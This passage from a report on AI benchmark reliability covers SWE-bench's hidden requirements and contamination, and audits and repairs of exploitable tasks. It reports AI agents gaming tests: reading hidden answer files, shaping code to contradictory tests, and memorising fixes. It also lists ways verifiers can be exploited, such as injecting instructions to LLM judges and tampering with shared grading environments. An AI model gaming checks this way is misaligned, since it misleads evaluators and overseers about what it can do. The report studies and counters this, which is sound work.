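A developer can also inflate a score by choosing which results to report, even when neither the model nor its training is at fault. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has a 70% chance of passing each one. Its average score is 70, but the best of ten complete runs will score about 77. A developer who reports only that run hasn't falsified anything. Vague rules make this easier. If a benchmark doesn't fix the harness, the number of attempts and the judge, the developer can try several combinations and publish the highest score. No verifier can detect this, because all the verdicts are real. The best protection is to fix these choices before the first run and publish every result.

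### Do harder tasks cause more cheating?

False passes matter more on hard tasks even if models don't cheat more often. They add (1 − t)a to the pass rate, where t is the model's true success rate and a is the false-pass rate, the share of its failed attempts that are marked as passes. If a rises from 0 to 0.5, a model that truly succeeds 90% of the time gains five percentage points, while one that succeeds 10% of the time gains 45. Most of a model's score on a very hard benchmark can therefore come from false passes.

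Roth and colleagues tested whether difficulty also makes models more likely to cheat. They used three games, each with a bug in its code and a hidden file containing the answer. A program recorded each time an agent used either one, so the experiment needed no judge. To make Wordle harder, where the player guesses a five-letter word, they reduced the number of guesses from six to two. They also increased the Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and scrambled a sliding puzzle with 50 random moves instead of five. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 games in total.

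For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty. The opportunities to cheat stayed the same, so this is better evidence that difficulty causes cheating than a comparison of unrelated tasks. But harder versions of some games also take longer. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, which gives an agent more time to look around. Wordle doesn't have this problem, because allowing fewer guesses makes the game both harder and shorter. The individual rates are imprecise because each combination had only ten runs. An agent that opened the answer file out of curiosity also counted as cheating.

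Models found and used the answer to a Wordle game less often when Roth and colleagues hid it more thoroughly. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read the answer file every time if the instruction told them where it was, and never if they had to search for it. Difficulty therefore seems to encourage cheating when a task becomes harder to solve honestly but no harder to cheat on.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) covers the extreme case, coding tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the instruction. One version changes a single expected value, so a test might require a prime-checking function to report that 7 isn't prime. The other version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one. The researchers told the agents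 to follow the instruction rather than the tests. Since the verifier rejects every correct solution, r is 1, and the pass rate equals (1 − t)a, the share of all runs that end in a false pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single changed value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of change. The SWE-bench tasks are more complex and involve many files, which could explain the gap, but the agents also had more tools there, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. A more relevant result is that letting agents resubmit after failing raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. One would expect this increase if some agents cheat only after an honest attempt fails.

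Two studies from 2026 suggest that models cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman made some tasks harder while leaving the same openings for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%. Increases this small could come from a few runs. Gui gave models 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway. These searches were rare on the easier tasks, and more models made them on the harder ones. However, Gui counts some searches outside the project that a programmer might make for innocent reasons. The harder tasks may also differ from the easier ones in ways other than difficulty.

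Making a task harder probably causes more cheating if it has a loophole, although the best evidence comes from games and the size of the effect on real work is unknown. Benchmark authors who make a task harder should therefore recheck the verifier, even if it worked well on the easier version.

### What clear wording can't fix

Models also game well-specified tasks, which weakens the case for blaming vagueness. ImpossibleBench instructed agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and explicitly told them not to shape their code to pass it. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. Auditors have also found exploitable verifiers in benchmarks with clear instructions.

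Clear wording reduces cheating, but the size of the effect varies widely. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose instruction with a strict one on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, found that an instruction to produce valid results lowered cheating by just 6.2 percentage points, from a base rate above 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with the instruction. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacks reduced cheating in all five models but didn't eliminate it.

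Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human can reduce cheating more than prohibiting it does. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Clear wording helps mainly by settling which results the task's author wants. Fewer agents then fail for choosing a different but reasonable reading, and an agent that breaks a rule can't have been unaware of it. Reviewers can also use the wording to recognize a false pass. If a task asks for a list of "top customers" and the phrase could mean almost anything, nobody can prove that a strange list is wrong.

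A verifier can accept a wrong result even when the instruction is perfect. Preventing this requires a verifier that checks the result itself, ideally on data the agent has never seen, and an environment where the agent can't access the answers or the grading. Thaman found that simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without lowering the rate of correct results.

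Clear instructions also make some of these protections fairer. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Some of that loss is natural, because programmers use tests to find mistakes. But tests can also contain requirements that the instruction doesn't mention, and an agent that can't see the tests has to guess those requirements. If the instruction is incomplete, the task's author has to choose between showing the tests, which invites agents to write code that fits only those tests, and hiding them, which fails agents for missing requirements they weren't given.

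## SWE-bench: when hidden requirements reward memory

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, and its instructions come from people who weren't writing for a benchmark. Its creators released it in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). They built each task from an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 Python projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. A developer had already resolved each issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that usually includes new tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its patch has to pass the new tests without breaking the old ones.

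This method saves a lot of work, but the tests fit the developers' own fix, which often came out of a long discussion that isn't in the issue. In 2024, OpenAI paid for software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. They rejected 68.3% for vague instructions, unfair tests or similar problems, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

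Verified soon became the standard coding benchmark. Epoch AI considered its error rate relatively low but noted that an experienced engineer could do about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

### What the tests required

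OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 59.4% of the tasks, the reviewers found faults that made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which declare what kind of data a variable holds. The official fix does part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, though the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can make pyreverse draw the right diagrams, but if its function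 is called something else, Python stops with an import error before the tests in that file can run.

In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for behavior that the instruction doesn't specify. The task sympy-18199 concerns a function that finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other reported problems in the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous faults.

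Both tasks are underspecified, and adding the function's name to one instruction and the two missing bug reports to the other would repair them.

### A ceiling near 84%

The audit found faults in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A fair solver, one that does everything the instruction asks but doesn't know the hidden requirements, would fail these 82 tasks and could score at most 83.6% (418 tasks). The best score at the time was 80.9%, only about 14 tasks lower.

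The ceiling is approximate. A fair solver might score slightly higher, because some of the 82 tasks are merely very difficult and an agent could name its function `get_annotation` by luck. It might score lower if any of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are faulty.

If 16% of tasks are faulty, the problem is easy to overlook while models are failing half the benchmark. When the best model fails only 19.1% of tasks, the faulty ones could account for as much as 86% of its failures.

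Later models scored well above the ceiling. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, or 475 tasks. Only 418 tasks were outside the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty, so the model must have passed at least 57 of those 82. Either the audit was too severe, or the model got the hidden requirements from somewhere other than the instruction.

### Memory supplies the missing requirement

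OpenAI had already seen signs of this in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725 from the web framework Django, require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django) and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

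The model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because the parameter appears in Django's release notes. The task uses code from before that release, so the model had information about a later version of the project. Many Django developers would have it too, but the task is supposed to measure whether a programmer can solve the problem from the issue and the old code.

Contamination helps most on underspecified tasks. Suppose a model writes a working fix with probability s and matches the hidden requirement with probability g, so its chance of passing is s × g. In a well-specified task nothing is hidden, so g is 1. If s is 0.9, the model passes 90% of the time, and remembering the entire solution can add at most ten percentage points. If the tests instead require an arbitrary name that the model would choose only 5% of the time, it passes 4.5% of the time, and remembering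 just the name raises its pass rate to 90%.

The effect on a whole benchmark can be large. Two equally skilled models could both have s = 0.9 on every task in Verified and g = 0.05 on the 82 faulty ones. If one remembers nothing and the other remembers the hidden requirement in half of the faulty tasks, they would score 76% and 83%. This seven-point gap comes entirely from memory, and it is larger than the improvement in the best score over the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

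Memory can also hide a model's weaknesses. To score 80.9%, a fair solver would have to solve about 97% of the 418 other tasks, but a model that passed 31 of the faulty tasks would need to solve only 89% of them.

To test how much models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to elicit details from each model. When a model appeared to have memorized a lot, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini described the problem and wrote out the exact correction to Django's rule for valid usernames. In another task, GPT-5's hint mentioned only a missing username, but GPT-5.2 also reproduced the fix's check for a missing password.

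The evidence from Claude is more ambiguous. It quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix deleted that comment and the code below it. Claude may therefore have remembered Astropy's old code rather than the fix.

OpenAI published examples instead of rates, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed doesn't necessarily use it during a test. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) measures a related ability, using the description of an issue to find the files that contain the bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarizes the results, saying that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. Memory would explain the gap, but so would file names that are easier to guess in the SWE-bench projects.

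### SWE-Bench Pro and the second withdrawal

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The company Scale AI had built Pro as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Scale AI had tried to prevent hidden requirements by adding to each issue a list of requirements and the names and formats of any new functions. When OpenAI probed for contamination, it found less in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But OpenAI hadn't yet audited Pro's tests as it had Verified's.

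It did so over the following months and withdrew the recommendation on July 8 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one, using the project's code to tell real omissions from things a programmer could look up. A researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

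Longer instructions had not solved the problem, partly because they can contradict the tests. One task is to write a function that writes out table-of-contents entries. The instructions require exact spacing and give an example with one space before the first vertical bar, but the tests require two, so an agent that follows the example exactly will fail.

Scale AI later confirmed that many of its tasks had faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and another company, repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 mainly needed changes to the grading software or the environment. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the instruction didn't mention.

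One such task was to write a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the tests expected "Sample", but agents reported the folder's full name, "Sample.app". Every agent setup had failed this task. After the researchers added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems they tested on it passed. The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained in the repaired benchmark. Much of Pro's apparent difficulty therefore came from its faults, although Dan and colleagues can't rule out that models remembered some of the fixes.

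### How models pass broken tasks

On the original version of Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprising for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. That is about 75 tasks, or at least a third of the broken ones. The minimum share is 28% if 27.4% of tasks are broken, as the agents estimated, and 42% if 34.1% are, as the engineers estimated.

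Some of these passes are easy to explain, because OpenAI's "broken" category includes tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete patch can pass without memory or luck. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, it must also have passed other broken tasks, and those passes still need explaining. They make up at least 5% of the benchmark (about 37 tasks) by the engineers' count, or 3.6% (about 26 tasks) by the agents'.

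The model may have remembered the fix, found it online during the run, or chosen the required name or value because most programmers would. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested how much such names matter, using 68 Pro tasks in which the tests and the official fix share newly introduced names. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9% of the tasks without Pro's extra lists, and 73.5% when given only the shared names, where each belonged, and how to call any functions.

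The model could therefore often manage without being told the names. An LLM judge rated how recoverable each name was, from 0 if the issue stated it to 3 if the developer chose it freely. The average was 1.88, close to the level for names that follow from convention. The model ran only once per task, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Its score fell to 57.4% when the researchers added descriptions of what each named item should do, and that drop is hard to explain unless chance played some part.

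Finally, the auditors may have misjudged some tasks. A test can look unfair to a reviewer even though every sensible solution passes it.

Pass rates can't show which explanation applies to a particular task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) suggests asking models for the hidden details with and without access to the project's code. A model that can supply a detail only when it sees the code has probably inferred it from the code. If the model needs only the issue, memory is a more likely explanation, especially if only models trained after the fix became public can supply the detail.

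### Suspect tasks and a competing auditor

In both audits, OpenAI examined only tasks that already looked suspicious. The 59.4% figure therefore applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with, not to all of Verified. We also can't tell from these audits how many faults there are among tasks that models usually pass, where memory could hide a missing requirement.

Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check the instruction and tests for every task in both benchmarks. They flagged a task if both models judged that its tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. This method flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. Among tasks that people had already classified as fair or unfair, it flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. Correcting for these error rates changes the estimate for Verified by less than a percentage point, but the classified tasks were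 clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

A flag doesn't mean a task is impossible. On average, the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the others. The pair flagged 13% of the tasks that engineers had expected to take less than 15 minutes, but 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. If the flags are right, the tasks that seemed hardest, and so best suited to testing strong models, were also the most likely to be unfair.

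To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests would accept more patches even if the flags were wrong, so the researchers also made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed, which supports the flags.

One of the flagged tasks is to make pylint follow a standard for where programs store their data, and the issue names the folder. The original tests require a different folder, and all 30 agents failed them. All 30 patches passed the looser tests. If every patch that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit, because a loosened test can accept a wrong patch.

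OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the results. The 80.3% score on Pro belonged to Claude Fable 5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic ran the test with its own harness and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro about a month later, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual Pro tasks, so outsiders can't check them.

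The conflict of interest is a reason to want those verdicts, but it doesn't undermine the main finding. Scale AI had a clear incentive to defend its own benchmark and still found unstated requirements in well over a hundred tasks. OpenAI had also withdrawn Verified, which it had created.

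## Finding and repairing exploitable tasks

OpenAI needed teams of engineers to find the faults in two versions of SWE-bench, whose scores had already been influencing product launches for months. In spring 2026, three research projects searched many benchmarks, with AI agents doing most of the work. The share of tasks they flagged ranged from about one in six to nearly all, mainly because the projects looked for different things.

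### Three audits

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that used Claude Opus 4.7 to review 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from developers' reports on leading models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Claude received each task's instruction, verifier and supporting files. It was told to imagine giving only the instruction to five experienced developers and to judge whether most of them could reliably produce a result that the verifier would accept. Tasks that were hard but clear counted as sound.

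Claude found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks, and minor ones that an expert could work around in another 15.1%. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. In one faulty question, the test-taker sees a painting and has to identify what kind of place it was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace, but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which was made for a convent in Florence.

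Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. The system also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had independently fixed 21 issues, and an audit with an older Claude model found 14 of them and part of three more, even though it could also read records of agents' runs. One issue it missed was in the query-optimize task. The instruction didn't forbid changes to the database, but the verifier uses a hash to check that the database file is unchanged, so an agent that sped up the query by adding an index would fail.

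False alarms and misses may roughly cancel out. If 73% of the flagged tasks are really faulty, and the audit finds two thirds of all faulty tasks, then about 28% of all tasks are faulty. This is only a plausibility check, because the two error rates were measured on different samples, and per issue rather than per task.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked only for tasks that an agent can pass by cheating. They took 1,860 tasks from five terminal benchmarks and added to each a request that the agent find a way past the verifier without doing the work. More than 40,000 runs produced 395 candidates, and further runs with three leading models confirmed 331 of them, or 17.8% of the original tasks. In about 62% of the cheating runs, the result passed every test but contained no real logic.

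An LLM judge separated cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers spot-checked its verdicts. The same six researchers published a slightly lower count of 323 exploitable tasks in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026). They checked 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is probably no higher than about 6%. They give the share of exploitable tasks as 16%, but it is 17.4% after removing 108 duplicates from their total of 1,968 tasks. Nobody knows how many exploitable tasks they missed, since a failed attempt to cheat doesn't show that cheating is impossible.

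In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more information. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's grading code, list its flaws, and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. BenchJack listed 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them.

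Running an exploit through the official grading process proves that it works, which is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. But a working exploit confirms only the flaws it uses, so some of the 219 could be false alarms. The study also doesn't show that models use these exploits in ordinary runs, and Wang and Li's team acknowledges that some might be hard for a model to construct.

BenchJack sorts flaws into eight classes:

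| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, on disk or online |
| Code execution in the verifier | The verifier runs text from the agent as a program |
| Instructions to the judge | An LLM judge may obey commands hidden in the answer it is grading |
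| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it happens to contain the expected words |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The verifier checks something easier than the task, or skips a check |
| Trust in untrusted output | The verifier relies on a report that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other classes of flaw, but a single one often exposed the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is.

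### One benchmark, three figures

All three projects examined Terminal-Bench, with very different results:

| Audit | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Major issues found by reading the task | 5.6% |
| Terminal Wrench | Tasks passed by agents told to cheat | 15.7% |
| BenchJack | Tasks passed by an exploit built from the grading code | 100% |

These figures are compatible. A task with clear instructions can still be exploitable if its verifier runs in an environment that the agent controls, and a task that requires an unstated file name is unfair to honest agents but may offer no way to cheat. The overall figures also cover different material, since Auto Benchmark Audit included medical questions and picture puzzles, while Terminal Wrench covered only terminal tasks.

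Audits that look for the same kind of fault can also produce different results. Auto Benchmark Audit found major issues in 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 11.6% of SWE-Bench Pro by reading the tasks, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 23% and 35%. Much of the gap depends on how serious a fault must be for an auditor to count it. Including minor issues raises Auto Benchmark Audit's figures to 11.4% and 31.1%.

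### Seven requirements for a task

An auditor needs a standard to judge tasks against. Bercovich lists seven requirements:

- **Verifiable:** a program can check the result and almost never makes a mistake, even if it runs hundreds of times.
- **Well-specified:** the instruction settles what counts as a correct result.
- **Solvable:** someone who knows exactly what to do can finish within the limits on time and resources.
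- **Difficult:** the task is hard for a good reason, such as the reasoning it takes.
- **Realistic:** somebody gets paid to do this kind of work, and does it in much the same way.
- **Outcome-verified:** the tests grade the result, whatever method the agent used.
- **Robust:** the task behaves the same over time and on any adequate machine.

These requirements can conflict. One Terminal-Bench task asked agents to extract a series of moves from a YouTube video. Having them get the video from the website was realistic, since a person would do the same. But a robust task can't depend on a live service, because YouTube could remove the video or block the download and make the task impossible. The maintainers put a copy of the video in the environment. This was sensible for a benchmark that compares scores from different months, although agents no longer have to deal with the website.

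### The repair loop

Repairing a task starts with proving that it can be solved from the information the agent gets. A reference solution that relies on private knowledge doesn't prove this. Bercovich asks the task's author for a complete path from the instruction to the accepted answer, with every step explained in the detail normal for the field. An author who can't provide this probably doesn't understand the task well enough to have written a reliable verifier.

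Next, the reviewer runs agents instructed to cheat. Bercovich automated these "please hack" runs for every task submitted to Terminal-Bench. Submitting empty answers, a check from BenchJack's list, takes even less effort. Any task that awards points for them has a faulty verifier.

Attackers find more exploits if they can read the verifier. Zhong and Segal's team tested this on KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics chips. The score is the reference program's runtime divided by the new program's runtime, so an agent can also raise it by slowing down the reference. On one task, attackers who could read the verifier exploited this twice, while a stronger model without that access never did in 49 attempts.

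The reviewer then reads the runs. Failed runs can reveal unfair requirements, and passing runs can reveal cheating that the verifier missed. An LLM can help, but it isn't reliable enough to replace repairing the task. In the Terminal Wrench study, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the cheating runs when it could see the agent's reasoning, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. When it could see only the agent's actions and their results, it caught 44%.

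Fixing the verifier usually takes several rounds, because a task can have more than one loophole. For example, agents found three independent ways to fake the setup of a virtual display. Some tasks can't be repaired by fixing the verifier alone. One required agents to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but no test run inside the container can distinguish this from ordinary deletion. The task's author has to change the testing environment or drop the task.

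Finally, the reviewer runs an honest solution again to check that the repair hasn't made the task impossible. Zhong and Segal's team automated the loop with three AI agents. A "hacker" attacks the verifier, a "fixer" repairs it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. The system keeps a repair only if the solver still passes.

Their KernelBench experiment shows why the last step matters. To save time, they replaced the solver with the reference solution. The repairs cut a stronger model's success at cheating from 76% to zero, but in several rounds the verifier also rejected every honest solution in the test. The fixer had blocked a standard function that the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution didn't use that function, so it kept passing and nobody noticed the error. After the researchers had the fixer relax the excessive checks, 98% of one model's honest attempts passed,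 as many as before the repairs, and cheating still never succeeded. Testing repairs against several different honest solutions is therefore much better than testing against one.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the team used an AI solver, which prevented total failures of this kind. Successful cheating by a stronger model fell from 39.2% to 16.7% of attempts, but the share of honest attempts accepted also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with the reference calculation, which stopped a trick but also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the calculation. Some of the other honest attempts that no longer passed may have been wrong results that the old tests had accepted, so the share of honest attempts wrongly rejected because of the fixes could be smaller than 11 percentage points.

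### What BenchJack's repairs achieved

BenchJack has a similar loop, in which a second coding agent repairs the benchmark after each attack. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack studied the repaired benchmarks and attacked again, it could still pass many tasks without solving them:

| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable after one round |
|---|---|
| WebArena | 6.4% |
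| OSWorld | 7.9% |
| AgentBench | 15.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.4% |
| NetArena | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% |
| SkillsBench | 89.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 94.6% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to whether the agent can influence what the verifier reads. If the agent and verifier share a container that the agent fully controls, a repair that protects one file leaves others open. The benchmark must then be redesigned so that the tests run somewhere the agent can't reach.

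Repairs continued on the four benchmarks at the top of the table. After three rounds, all four were below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld were at zero. That is a large improvement, but zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. BenchJack's loop also has no honest solver to check that the repaired tasks can still be passed. The KernelBench experiment is a reason to include that check, even for a benchmark that nobody can cheat on.

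### Corrections, audit trails and retirement

Scores on a repaired benchmark aren't directly comparable with scores on the original. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor proposes treating benchmarks like open-source software, where anyone can report a fault and maintainers release small numbered corrections. Evaluators would then need to rerun models only on the changed tasks. A benchmark maintainer replied that constant updates defeat the purpose of a fixed test. Rerunning complex benchmarks is slow, and companies often withdraw old models, so nobody can test them on the new version.

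Terminal-Bench has since released such a correction. Version 2.1 revises 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). Updating a model's score therefore means rerunning it on less than a third of the tasks. If a correction changes only the tests, evaluators can regrade saved results without rerunning the model. They can still compare a withdrawn model with new ones on the 61 unchanged tasks if someone published its result for each task. The maintainer's objection justifies releasing corrections rarely and numbering them clearly, but not leaving known faults in place.

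Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what protects against contamination, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any subset of cleaner tasks. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the benchmark contains.

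Rescoring agents without the flawed tasks can change their ranking. When Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor issue from SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three agents kept their places, but another rose eight places and one fell eight. When they removed only the tasks with major issues, most agents moved by two places or fewer.

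Higher scores alone don't prove that the removed tasks were faulty, since removing any set of hard tasks would have a similar effect. A developer could also exclude only the flagged tasks that its own model fails. Auto Benchmark Audit publishes the evidence for every finding to make this easier to detect. A developer should also choose the exclusion rule before seeing any scores, and report the original score next to the new one.

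Some benchmarks need to be retired rather than corrected. Setting a rule in advance would make that decision depend less on whose model is leading. Maintainers could reasonably retire a benchmark when it has about as many confirmed faulty tasks as the best model has failures, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, or when its design has a flaw that repairs can't fix. Scattered faults in individual tasks are a weaker reason, since maintainers can correct or remove those tasks. A benchmark that no longer ranks the best models may still be useful for weaker ones, since faulty tasks don't cause most of their failures.

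### How far to trust an AI auditor

AI auditors are cheap, and they can find faults that remain after human review. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task, or a few hundred dollars for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had received an average of three hours of human review per task, and its creators had also run an agent that tried to cheat. Gabor then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered the instruction, and the model flagged 15 tasks. Two were false alarms and three were outside Gabor's expertise, but several of the others had real faults. In one, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website, while copies of the finished files were in another folder.

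Auto Benchmark Audit missed this fault, although it used a newer Claude model and a more elaborate procedure. When it could read only the task, it caught on average just 53% of the major issues it reported when it also had records of agents' runs. A clean report from one AI auditor therefore doesn't show that a task is sound, and combining several inexpensive audits should catch more.

False alarms do more harm if task authors act on them automatically. Bercovich considers AI very good at reviewing tasks, but finds that tasks get worse when authors also use AI to answer the reviews, because they satisfy one comment after another until the task becomes artificial. An AI auditor may also have been trained on the official solution, which could make a hidden requirement look obvious.

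Human review has its own weaknesses. An earlier generation of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, and these reviewers tidied up tasks whose basic idea was wrong. Bercovich now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have built one before. Such people are scarce, so it makes sense for AI auditors to search every task and for experts to judge the ones flagged. Experts should also check some unflagged tasks to learn what the auditors miss.

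### Defects worth keeping

A task with a loophole can show whether a model cheats when it has the chance, which a sound task can't. ImpossibleBench uses contradictory tests for this purpose, and Terminal Wrench preserves its 331 exploitable tasks, with records of models exploiting them, for research on how to detect cheating.

This is a good reason to keep faulty tasks in a separate collection, but not to leave them in a benchmark of ability. Readers couldn't tell how much of a single score came from skill and how much from willingness to cheat.

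Planted loopholes, like those in Roth and colleagues' games, are better for testing honesty than accidental ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* adds two kinds to existing tasks, a hidden solution and readable tests. It measures only the use of these planted loopholes, so a model could exploit an accidental one without this showing in the results. The researchers therefore built it on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, in which the maintainers had already repaired many accidental loopholes.

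## When a benchmark stops telling the best models apart

Even a benchmark without loopholes or unfair tests can stop being useful. If the best models all score within a point or two of each other, buyers can no longer use the scores to choose between them, and researchers can no longer use them to tell whether a new model is an improvement. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first is true, they call it stagnated.

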